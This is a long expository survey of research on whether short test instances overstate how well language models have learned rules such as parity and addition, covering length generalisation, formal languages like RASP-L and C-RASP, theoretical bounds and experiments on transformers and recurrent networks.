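# Do short tests overstate how well AI models have learned a rule?

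## What a short test of a rule measures

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. People now use these models to calculate, write code and check documents. Much of this work follows rules that apply to inputs of any size. For example, the procedure for adding two three-digit numbers also works for two 300-digit numbers. Tests of these rules mostly use small cases, and it is not obvious how well a model that passes them would do on large ones.

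Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. For 1011 the answer is yes, since there are three. *TEL'M* (2024), a proposal for how to evaluate language models, uses parity as its worked example and gives two facts about it. First, a machine with only two states, "even" and "odd", can compute parity for a string of any length by reading from left to right and switching state at every 1. Second, flipping any single bit flips the answer, so a procedure that overlooks even one position will be wrong on half of all strings.

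Now suppose someone writes out every string of one to eight bits with its parity beside it.

| String | Is the number of ones odd? |
|---|---|
| 0 | no |
| 1 | yes |
| 00 | no |
| 01 | yes |
| … | … |
| 11111110 | yes |
| 11111111 | no |
| any string of nine bits | no entry |

The finished table has 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 256 = 510 entries. A tester who keeps to eight bits or fewer can try them all without finding an error. The table has no entries for nine-bit strings, and adding them takes 512 new entries, more than it held before. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) similarly point out that a large enough neural network may solve a task of any fixed size by memorising such a table. They also note that because only 256 strings of eight bits exist, the same string can easily appear in both the training data and the test set, which should contain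 only new strings.

### Four ways to pass

A perfect score on strings of up to eight bits has at least four possible explanations. The model may have learned the rule, learned a shortcut, or memorised particular examples, or it may know the rule but sometimes make mistakes applying it.

To have learned the rule, a model would have to run the two-state procedure or another that gives the same answers at every length. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can do this. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) constructs a three-layer transformer that is right on strings of every length. This does not show that training can produce such a network, and the early results were poor. In the experiments of *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), trained transformers did no better than chance on parity once the test strings were five or more tokens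 longer than the training strings.

A model may have memorised instances, in something like the table of 510 entries. This is especially plausible for short problems because there are so few of them. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, compared with roughly 10^80 pairs of forty-digit numbers, so a large body of text could plausibly contain the sum of every two-digit pair.

A shortcut, which falls somewhere between the two, is a procedure that gives the rule's answers on some instances but not on others. A natural shortcut for parity is to count the ones, then recall whether that count is odd. This works for any arrangement of the ones, so it is more than memorising strings, but it still needs a remembered answer for every possible count. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote this procedure and two step-by-step ones as programs that they could convert directly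 into transformers. They then removed the parts of each program that were not used on the training strings, which had up to 20 bits. The reduced counting program could still handle strings of 21 to 40 bits if their number of ones had occurred in training, but it failed on strings with more ones than that. Transformers they trained in the ordinary way, on inputs and answers alone, showed much the same pattern. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) gives the same explanation, that longer strings produce sums the network did not encounter in training.

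Philosophers know the general problem from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply to language models. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Everything that person has done fits addition, and it fits equally well an operation that Kripke called "quus":

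x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

We can't tell from any past sum which of the two rules the person was following. Training can produce a rule like quus, even though quus looks contrived. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) trains small machines with a spatial memory to add binary numbers. When the training inputs had at most ten symbols, the machines could learn a false rule that matched addition on the training sums but not beyond them. Training on inputs of up to twenty symbols almost eliminated the false rule, and the machines then added hundred-bit numbers. What counts as "short" therefore depends on the rule and the learner, and there are proofs about when short instances can and cannot identify a rule.

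The remaining errors are slips, like those of a person who knows how to add but still gets some long columns wrong. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, run with its separate reasoning mode off. The task was to say whether a list of 25 bits held more ones than zeros. In its written working, the model followed a sound plan, which was to count both and compare, but it miscounted, reporting 13 ones and 12 zeros when ones were not the majority. Slips like this may hardly show on short instances, but they cause more failures on long ones because every extra step is another chance to make one.

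Wei (2026) argues in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* that a rule such as addition admits no exceptions, so any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has learned something else, not that it sometimes slips. On this view, a child who understands addition does not occasionally answer that 2 + 2 is 5. This seems right for 2 + 2 but not for forty-digit sums, which the same child will sometimes get wrong. Barman and colleagues use a more practical test. They accept that a model following a rule may get gradually worse because of memory or numerical precision, but they take a sudden collapse just past the training lengths as the sign that it had learned no rule.

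*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can follow a chain of stated links, from A to B and from B to C. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would both have passed a test made only of single links, but their results differed widely on longer chains. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, stayed below 1% error, though its error rate rose gradually as the chains grew. DeepSeek-V3.2, which did not write out its reasoning in this test, erred on about 58% of two-link chains and about 85% of three-link chains.

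Even when asked to show its working, a model can give a correct answer without correctly writing out the steps of the rule. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit recursive rule for addition and asked them to write down every intermediate state and the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of states. The model may well have reached the other 66 by a sound method it already had, so this is not evidence that it could not add. But the correct sums alone were a bad guide to whether it had applied the rule it was given.

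### Transformers in brief

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. It passes them all through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token gather information from other tokens, weighting some more than others. Attention alone carries little information about order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the sequence. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. To write text, the model produces one token, appends it to the input, and runs again.

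A model that must answer at once uses the same number of layers for eight bits as for eight hundred. If it first writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, each new token adds another pass through the network. Altabaa and colleagues cite proofs that, with enough of these steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation. Developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

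Positional encoding causes a different problem. One of the step-by-step parity programs that Shaw and colleagues studied refers to positions by absolute number. If we keep only the parts of the program that training on 20-bit strings exercises, it fails on longer strings because nothing specifies what position 21 looks like. The version that refers only to "the position before this one" works at every length. Neither failure comes from running out of context, since a 40-bit string takes up a negligible part of a modern context window.

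### What counts as long

Instance length is the size of one problem, measured by a stated quantity. The quantity needs stating because the obvious candidates disagree. Each of these problems has 40 input symbols, leaving aside the wording of the question:

| Problem | Steps in a simple procedure | Deepest nesting | Symbols in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 40 bits, 3 of them ones | 40 bits read, 3 changes of state | none | 1 |
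| Parity of 40 bits, 30 of them ones | 40 bits read, 30 changes of state | none | 1 |
| Sum of two 20-digit numbers | 20 columns | none | 20 or 21 |
| Are 20 bracket pairs, side by side, balanced? | 40 brackets read | 1 | 1 |
| Are 20 bracket pairs, one inside the next, balanced? | 40 brackets read | 20 | 1 |

The measure of length a tester chooses can decide the result. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues kept every training and test string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range and, on average, no better than guessing outside it. The researchers also trained models on small programs that assign values to variables, where the longest chain of dependencies mattered more than the number of lines. The models did well on programs with more lines than any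 in training, provided that chain was no longer than in training.

Output length can also vary while the question stays the same. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tests a network that learns the meaning of new words from a few examples. The paper changes the meaning of one word from "copy three times" to "copy n times" without changing the question. The network succeeded on rules with outputs of 2 to 8 symbols, the lengths in its training data, and failed on every rule outside that range. In reasoning models, the length of the chain of thought can vary too. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) asked models for the item at a given position in a list. Doubling the list made the average correct response about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long, even though the answer was always one number.

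The training range is the set of instance lengths that a model saw in training. Researchers know this range when they train the model themselves. Altabaa and colleagues, for example, trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. When a company releases a model, people outside the company usually don't know its training range, so they can't be certain which test instances are longer than those it saw in training.

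Length generalisation means performing correctly on instances longer than those in the training range. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li define a strict version for learning algorithms. The algorithm receives every string of up to N symbols, along with the rule's answers, and it length-generalises if the function it returns equals the rule on all strings. Experiments can check only a finite range of lengths beyond N.

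Compositional generalisation is correct performance on new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. In SCAN, a benchmark that Shaw and colleagues also use, a model must translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions (JUMP JUMP). For a model trained on "jump" and "walk twice" but never "jump twice", the last command is a new combination, but it is the same length as "walk twice".

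Under exact match scoring, an answer counts only if it is entirely correct, so a 20-digit sum with one wrong digit scores zero. This makes long outputs harder to get right, and it makes yes-or-no tasks look easier than they are, since guessing on a parity task earns 50%. Altabaa and colleagues correct for guessing with (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the score of the best constant answer. They count a parity task as solved at 90% on this scale, which requires a raw accuracy of 95%.

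A length sweep repeats one task at increasing instance lengths and reports accuracy at each. Laber and colleagues ran one on parity, addition, bracket matching and list lookup, with 100 problems at each of twelve sizes from 2 to 500. Accuracy fell gradually as size increased. A test at any single size would have measured accuracy at that size, but not how quickly accuracy fell as the problems got larger.

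### When a short test overstates

A score on short instances of a rule can be accurate for those instances and still overstate what a model has learned, if readers infer from it that the model will succeed at lengths where it fails. The question is therefore how often a model that answers correctly up to some length fails at the greater lengths people extend that score to, and why.

Anyone who relies on an evaluation eventually applies its results to problems longer than the ones it tested. For example, a firm may test a model on ten-line invoices and then use it on thousand-line ledgers. Ordinary test sets will not show whether the model can handle the ledgers, because they contain few long problems. Anil and colleagues measured the lengths of proofs in a public archive and of worked solutions in a mathematics dataset, and found that in both the number of examples falls quickly as length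 increases. They also found that results on short problems did not show which models would do well on long ones. They trained copies of one network on the same parity data, changing only training settings such as the learning rate. The copies had roughly the same error within the training range but performed very differently on longer strings.

A test can also understate how well a model has learned a rule. Altabaa and colleagues gave parity to five released models with reasoning switched off, and none solved it at 128 bits. One of them, GPT-5 (a 2025 model), did solve it at that size when allowed a medium amount of reasoning. On binary addition, GPT-5 sometimes ran out of tokens before it answered, which counted as a mistake. This happened most at intermediate lengths, so in three of the four input formats accuracy did not fall steadily with length, and a tester who stopped at those lengths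 would have put the model's limit too low. Leaving out the unfinished answers would have raised accuracy there by up to 58 percentage points.

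## What theory proves about learning a rule from short instances

A model can learn a rule only if its architecture can compute it, meaning that one fixed setting of the weights gives the right answer on inputs of every length. Research on expressivity is about which rules a given architecture can compute, and research on learnability is about whether training on short instances will find such a setting.

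### Which rules a transformer can compute

Much of the work on expressivity concerns state tracking, which means working out the current state of something after a sequence of updates. Parity, which has two states, is a simple case. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) presents StateBench, a benchmark that sorts these problems into four levels by the kind of update they involve. Each level includes the levels below it.

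| Level | Kind of update | Line of code | Technical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write once | `let x = 4` | r-trivial |
| 2 | overwrite by value | `x = 2`, after an earlier `x = 4` | aperiodic |
| 3 | update from own value | `x = x + 5` | soluble |
| 4 | copy or swap between variables | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | general finite |

The variables can take only a limited number of values, so the sum at level 3 wraps around like the hours on a clock. Parity is a level 3 problem because each 1 in the string applies the update x = x + 1, where x can only be 0 or 1 and wraps from 1 back to 0.

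The levels follow from a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, which shows that every machine with a finite number of states breaks down into a chain of basic machines of a few kinds. Level 1 needs only a switch that stays on once turned on. Level 2 adds the flip-flop, a cell that holds the latest value written to it. Level 3 adds counters that wrap around at a prime number. Level 4 adds machines for which the order of updates matters in ways that counters cannot reproduce, such as one that tracks five objects as they swap places. A researcher can prove that an architecture can express a level by building each basic machine from a few layers and then stacking them.

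For transformers, the answer depends on numerical precision, which is the number of digits the network keeps in its internal arithmetic. Attention often has to average over the whole input. With a fixed number of digits, any one token's share of a very long input rounds to zero, so that token no longer affects the average. The results below also cover Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that reads its input one token at a time and updates a fixed-size grid of numbers. The eigenvalues of each update describe how it rescales those numbers. A negative eigenvalue flips a sign, which is a natural way to alternate between two states.

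| Network | Precision | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | fixed throughout | level 1 |
| Transformer | fixed, except inside attention | level 1 and part of level 2 |
| Transformer | grows with the logarithm of the input length | nothing beyond level 3 |
| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | fixed | levels 1 and 2 and part of level 3 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | fixed | all four levels |

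The first row holds for one way of rounding sums. Under another, a fixed-precision transformer can also express some level 2 rules. The third row relies on the common but unproved assumption that circuits of fixed depth (a class called TC0) cannot solve everything that circuits of slowly growing depth (NC1) can. A transformer that answers at once has a fixed depth, so it falls in TC0. An idealised transformer, whose attention averages equally over the best-matching tokens, can express all level 3 rules at this precision. It is not known whether ordinary attention can do the same.

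We can't use any of this to predict what training will find, as we saw with parity. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that transformers learn rules both inside and outside the classes defined by expressivity theory, so those classes predict length generalisation poorly.

### From RASP-L to C-RASP

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposed the first widely used predictor in 2023, as a conjecture. It builds on RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. RASP programs have no loops, and each line corresponds to at most one layer. RASP-L is a restricted version that limits what a program can do with positions. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it cannot, for example, halve a position to find the middle of the input.

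The conjecture is, loosely, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. Under the conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs on a task if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must solve it, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but differs from the rule on other inputs.

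The paper tested this on seven tasks. Four had short programs: counting up from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four. For instance, a model trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect at 100. The researchers could find no simple program for the other three tasks, which were addition, parity and copying a string with repeated symbols, and models failed on them. The two copying tasks show why the restriction on positions matters. If no symbol repeats, a model can look up the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows it in the original. If symbols repeat, the one it looks up may appear in several places, and the model must work out its position by arithmetic that RASP-L forbids.

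More persuasive, to my reader's eye or anyone's, would be a prediction made in advance, and the paper has some.

A short program can do addition when the sum is written with the units digit first and each digit is labelled, because each carry then depends only on digits already written. With that format, most models added 50-digit numbers perfectly once the training numbers were longer than 40 digits, even when a carry ran the whole length of the sum.

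The main evidence against the conjecture is *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a master's thesis from the University of Washington. It generated hundreds of tasks from the shortest RASP-L programs, rather than picking a few by hand, and transformers did not length-generalise on them. Some failures occurred only because the models did not stop writing at the right place, and supplying the correct output length fixed them. The others are harder to dismiss. They could still be consistent with the conjecture, because a randomly generated program may have a simpler rival that agrees with it on short strings, which would break the third condition. But such exceptions make the conjecture hard to test, and nobody could prove that a task lay outside RASP-L because nobody had fully defined it.

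Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced it with something more exact, using C-RASP, a small formal language of counting operations. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, each of which computes a count or a truth value at every position in the string. A line can check which symbol is at the current position or count the positions so far where an earlier line was true. It can also add, subtract or compare counts, or combine truth values with "and" and "not". The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. A version for models with positional encodings can also refer to nearby positions and to positions that recur at regular intervals.

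The following program, adapted from *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026), accepts strings of balanced brackets nested at most four deep. "Opens" and "closes" are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far.

| Line | Content | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens − closes ≥ 0 | a closing bracket has nothing to close |
| 2 | opens − closes ≤ 4 | the nesting is too deep |
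| 3 | line 1 and line 2 | either problem exists at this position |
| 4 | line 3 has been true at every position so far | either problem has occurred anywhere up to here |
| 5 | opens = closes | some bracket is still open, or there are too many closing ones |
| 6 | line 4 and line 5 | the program rejects the string |

On the string `())(`, the number of opens minus closes after each bracket is 1, 0, −1, 0. Line 5 is true at the end because there are two brackets of each kind. But line 1 is false at the third bracket, so line 4 is false from there on and the program rejects the string. The program doesn't depend on the input's length, so the same six lines work for a million brackets. It has two layers because line 4 in effect counts the positions where line 3 is false, and line 3 itself depends on counts.

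C-RASP has no operation for taking a remainder, and Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity. More surprisingly, they prove the same for the flip-flop, the basic machine of level 2. The number of times each value has been written does not determine which was written last, and no combination of counts does either.

For rules that do have a C-RASP program, the proven guarantee applies to a hypothetical learner that sees the rule's answers on every string up to some length. Among the transformers that reproduce all of those answers, it picks one that is close to the simplest, by a score that combines factors including the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. The existence of a C-RASP program limits how high this score can go, and only a finite number of algorithms score within that limit.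 Each wrong algorithm disagrees with the rule on some string, so it is ruled out once the training strings are long enough to include that one. Eventually only correct algorithms remain, so from some training length onward the transformers the learner picks are also right on strings twice as long.

The guarantee does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding numbers of any length. To see why, suppose an input is split into two halves of 1,000 symbols each. If a rule meets the theorem's conditions, the network can process the second half using little more than some counts from the first, and a count up to 1,000 takes about ten bits. To check whether two halves made of zeros and ones are identical, the network would need all 1,000 bits of the first half.

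Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of a standard set of 17 rules and proved that none exists for the other four. The models generalised to the longer strings on the 13 rules that have programs and failed on the other four.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues have since given a reasonably fast procedure that decides whether any rule a finite-state machine can compute has a C-RASP program. Small differences between rules can change the answer. For example, one rule accepts strings made by joining the blocks ab and bbaa, and another accepts strings made by joining ab and aabb. If each a is a step up and each b is a step down, then under the second rule a path at height one may climb to two if it has just come up from zero, but not if it has already been to two since it last touched zero.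 Tracking this requires a flip-flop, so the second rule has no C-RASP program. The first rule has one because running counts of the steps at each height are enough. Transformers trained on the two rules perform sharply differently on strings longer than those in training.

The researchers also trained transformers on 125 rules, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. On rules with a C-RASP program, accuracy stayed close to perfect well past the training range. On the others, it fell quickly, typically soon after 50 symbols. The set-up favoured the models, since the researchers chose the settings that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best run. The models also had no positional encodings, so they were quite different from commercial language models. But the selection makes the result useful for interpreting short tests, because every model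 in the comparison had a perfect score on test strings of up to 50 symbols.

### How long the examples must be

The guarantee for C-RASP says that the learner succeeds eventually, without saying when. Chen and colleagues made the missing quantity precise and called it length complexity. Fix a way of writing rules down, so that every rule has a size. For two different rules, look for the shortest string on which they disagree. The length complexity N(c) is the largest such length over all pairs of different rules of size at most c:

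N(c) = max over rules f ≠ g of size at most c of min { length of x : f(x) ≠ g(x) }.

Suppose a learner knows that the rule has size at most c and sees the correct answer for every string of up to N(c) symbols. It can check every rule up to that size against those answers and discard any that gets one wrong, which leaves only the correct rule. If it sees only shorter strings, two different rules can fit all the answers, and the learner can't tell which is correct.

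For finite-state machines with c states, Chen and colleagues prove that strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to learn the rule. Parity needs two states, so the seven strings of up to two symbols, including the empty one, suffice. This is consistent with the eight-bit table, which fits 510 strings but gives no answers for longer ones. Treated as a machine that rejects anything longer than eight bits, the table needs more than two states, so the learner has excluded it in advance. A tester who cannot rule out larger machines needs longer strings.

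They also prove a bound for one-layer C-RASP programs of a simple kind, which compare the number of ones in a string with its length. Such a program accepts if

a × (number of ones) − b × (length) − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in absolute value. Majority, the question of whether a string has more ones than zeros, is an example, with a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0. Each program draws a straight line on a chart of ones against length. Two lines with nearly the same slope may separate only far out, but they do so within a length proportional to T². For a restricted kind of two-layer program with K counting heads in its first layer, the bound is T raised to a power proportional to K.

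Chen and colleagues left open the case of general two-layer programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that, for these programs, no algorithm can take c and return a number guaranteed to be at least N(c). N(c) is finite for each c, because there are only finitely many rules of that size, but it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The earlier two-layer result still holds, because the programs it covers lack constant terms and cannot express even the bracket rule above.

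The proof relies on Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues turn each equation into a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution.

They first break the equation into small steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. The value of a variable is the number of times its letter appears in the string. Constants and sums are then easy, since C-RASP can compare counts directly. Multiplication takes a trick. For 2 × 3 = 6, the program accepts this string (without the spaces):

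`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are markers that let the program check the pattern by counting. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. These rules, together with some conditions on the order of the letters, force each group to contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. The full program joins the strings for all the steps with separators and requires each variable to have the same count in every segment.

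If N(c) had a computable bound, we could check every string up to that bound to see whether this program agrees with one that rejects everything. If the two agreed on all those strings, they would define the same rule and the equation would have no solution. Otherwise, it would have one. This method would decide whether any Diophantine equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do, so the bound cannot be computable. Chen and colleagues had shown more generally that a computable bound exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule.

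The impossibility depends on counts that can grow without limit. Real computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a transformer that rounds its numbers inside attention as well as outside can count only up to some threshold. For these fixed-precision transformers, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a bound that is exponential in the size of the network, and they prove that no much smaller bound is possible in the worst case. For example, the rule "accept strings of exactly 1,000,000 a's" takes about 20 bits to write down, apart from a few fixed symbols, because 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits. If a is the only letter, this rule differs from "reject everything" only on the string of a million a's.

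So far the learner has been given every string up to the length limit, but real training and testing use samples. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the number of strings and their length together. They compare a fixed-precision transformer that computes the rule with one that the learner has produced, using a machine that reads a string and tracks whether the two have disagreed yet. The machine can never return to a state it has left, and they calculate a limit, C, on how many times it can change state. If the two transformers agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

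With random strings over an alphabet of s symbols, each new symbol moves the machine forward with a probability of at least 1/s until it reaches a state it cannot leave. No number of strings shorter than C gives a guarantee. Strings of length C do, but the number required may be proportional to s to the power C, because few of them are sure to reach the end of the chain. Lengthening the strings to s × C cuts that number by a factor of at least half of s to the power C. With two symbols and C = 10, for example, doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts it by a factor of at least 512. Lengthening the strings beyond s × C helps little, and adding more strings is more useful.

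Henry and colleagues checked the pattern with ordinary training on three families of tasks, including reporting whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared. When they tested at five times the training length, models needed far fewer training strings if those strings were longer. The bounds don't give usable figures for real models, because their constants are enormous at the precision normally used in training. The argument still applies to testing wherever a fixed-precision transformer could compute the rule, so a thousand short test strings may all miss a difference that a few longer ones would reveal.

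### What a chain of thought adds

All the limits so far apply to a model that answers without intermediate steps. A chain of thought lifts the limits on what a transformer can express, even at level 4, because the model can write down the current state and read it back on the next pass. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, most models that tracked parity by writing a running "even" or "odd" beside the labelled position of each 1 began to generalise to 50 bits once they had trained on strings of more than 35. But models that had learned to find the most common symbol well without intermediate text did worse when given a working-out format that had no short RASP-L program.

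Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, ask how much of this extra power remains if we also require a length guarantee like the one Huang and colleagues proved. If a C-RASP program can generate the chain of thought using a fixed set of tokens, the rule lies in TC0, the same fixed-depth class that limits a transformer answering without a chain of thought. Tracking five objects as they swap places is probably outside TC0. A transformer with a chain of thought can express this task, but if the usual assumption about TC0 holds, the guarantee would not cover it, however the steps were written with a fixed set of tokens.

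Parity is in the class, so a suitable format exists. For the input 1101, the model writes E O E O, alternating between "even" and "odd", and stops when it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input. The last letter, O, is the answer. Stopping at the right point only requires comparing two counts, which C-RASP allows. Transformers trained on this format with inputs of up to 30 symbols generalised well to 60, while a more obvious step-by-step format failed.

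Harder rules pose two obstacles. The model has to find a particular place in a long text, and it has to find the latest of several values written for the same thing, as in the flip-flop problem. Kraus and colleagues deal with the first by giving every position a unique label, called a signpost. For the second, they have the model record only changes, with the old value and the new one, so that it can work out the current value by counting instead of searching for the latest entry. For example, if a cell has gone from 0 to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again, it has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so its value must now be 1. They prove that, with both methods and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any computer program at every length, using a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the program's running time.

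So a test's result depends partly on the format of the chain of thought. A model may solve long instances when it writes its steps one way and fail when it writes them another way, and short instances might not show the difference.

### From the worst case to a particular model

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues argue that their negative result should apply even more strongly to real training, since their learner has every example up to a given length and fits them all perfectly. They are right about guarantees that cover every rule in the class, but individual rules may still be easy to learn. The long strings in the proof come from programs built to encode equations, and nobody asks a language model to learn such programs. Majority is also a C-RASP rule, and transformers easily learn it from short strings.

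A rule without a C-RASP program falls outside the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, but their main theorem does not imply that a transformer must fail on it at twice the training length. The evidence that transformers fail on such rules comes from experiments, mostly on small transformers trained from scratch. In StateBench's training runs, transformers lost accuracy on long strings even at level 1, where in theory they can express the rule.

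A more practical objection is that nobody needs a rule to hold at every length. If a model's procedure differs from addition only beyond a billion digits, it is as good as addition for any purpose, so the uncomputable bound has little practical importance. The exponential bound is harder to dismiss, because rules can first differ at lengths that people do use. For example, a network that keeps 16 bits of precision can compute a rule whose answer changes only when a symbol has appeared 65,536 times, and a long document can contain that many.

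A single wrong answer proves that a model does not always apply the rule, though it may be a slip. Correct answers on all strings up to some length identify the rule only if the tester can also limit how complicated the model's procedure might be, as with the two-state machines that seven strings were enough to tell apart. For a language model with billions of weights, any limit based on its size alone would be far too loose to help, so short tests cannot prove either that it has learned a rule or that it has not.

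## Models trained on short instances and tested on longer ones

Researchers who train a model themselves choose the range of lengths it trains on, so they can be certain that a test on longer instances measures length generalisation. They can also first check that the model has learned the short cases by testing it on new instances within that range.

Early arithmetic experiments used this design, and models trained on 15-digit addition failed at 20 digits. They may have failed because they had no procedure that works at both lengths, because they mishandled positions in the sequence that they never saw in training, or because they stopped writing too soon. More recent experiments partly separate these causes and measure how far past the training length models stay accurate.

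### How far accuracy lasts

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes six kinds of network trained from scratch on StateBench, the benchmark with four levels of state tracking. Each network had 275 million parameters (adjustable weights). The training sequences had 8 to 256 updates to a set of variables, and the test sequences had up to 64,000, which is 250 times the longest in training.

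The researchers built all four levels from the same sequences, starting with level 4, in which some updates swap two variables. For level 3, they replaced each swap with an addition to the variable's own value. For level 2, they wrote in the value that the swap would have copied, and for level 1, they wrote the variable's starting value again. The number of variables and the positions of the updates therefore stay the same, and only the kind of update changes.

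Two of the networks were transformers, one with no positional encoding and one with rotary encoding (RoPE). RoPE rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that depends on the token's position, which lets attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. The rest were versions of the recurrent network Gated DeltaNet, alone or combined with transformer layers.

| Network | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 |
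|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no positional encoding | accuracy falls as soon as sequences pass 256 updates | errors even within the training range |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | accuracy lasts to roughly 10 times the training length | errors even within the training range |
| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | perfect at all lengths | perfect within the training range, then falls at once |
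| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | perfect at all lengths | accuracy lasts to roughly 10 times the training length |
| Hybrids | near-perfect at all lengths | accuracy lasts longer with negative eigenvalues than without |

The second row shows that even a test of length generalisation can be too short. Someone who trained the rotary transformer on up to 256 updates and tested it on 1,000 could have concluded that it had learned the rule, but a test at 64,000 would have shown that it had not. The last two rows also show that a model may not learn a rule in training even if it can express it. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can express every level 4 rule, but training on 256 updates did not produce a version that stayed accurate on longer sequences.

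The researchers measured length by sensitivity as well as by the number of updates. Sensitivity is the number of steps at which changing a variable's value could still change the final answer. Its average is low at levels 1 and 2, because an overwritten value no longer affects the answer, and much higher at levels 3 and 4. Level 4 sequences with higher sensitivity were harder, even for networks that had learned the level within the training range. Sorting the training data from low to high sensitivity made almost no difference. In a benchmark of short Python functions, sensitivity clustered at the very low and very high ends, so real code contains both kinds of problem.

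Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested only at twice the training length but covered many more conditions. Their main task was to add a list of whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 2 this is parity. They used moduli from 2 to 100, maximum training lengths from 5 to 30, and three formats for the answer. For the list 2 1 0 3 4 and a modulus of 5, the formats are:

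| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 2 3 3 1 0, after reading the whole list |
| Aligned chain of thought | each of 2 3 3 1 0 as soon as it reads the matching number |

At twice the training length, six-layer transformers scored at about chance in every format. Two recurrent networks, an older type called an LSTM and a newer state-space model, were almost always perfect with the aligned format but fell to about chance with the ordinary chain of thought. A recurrent network has to fit everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, and the ordinary chain of thought requires it to go back over the whole list from that memory.

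The transformers' failure may partly reflect their design, which follows GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learns a separate set of numbers for each position. If training stops at position 30, the numbers for later positions keep their random initial values, and this alone can ruin an answer. Untrained positions can't explain every transformer's failure, because the StateBench transformers had no learned positions and still failed. But they do make a GPT-2-style model's score at twice the training length weak evidence about whether it has learned a rule.

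### Separate solutions for separate lengths

Ebrahimi and colleagues also have evidence that avoids this difficulty, because it comes entirely from within the training range. They measured how many training examples a network needs to learn the task at one length, for each length separately, and how many it needs to learn all the lengths together. The ratio is the sharing factor:

κ = (total examples needed by separate models, one for each length) / (examples needed by one model for all lengths).

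Suppose a model needs 100 examples to learn each of nine lengths separately. If what it learns at one length works at the others, it might need only 100 examples for all nine, and κ would be 9. If it learns each length from scratch, it needs 900 and κ is 1. A value below 1 means learning one length makes it harder to learn another.

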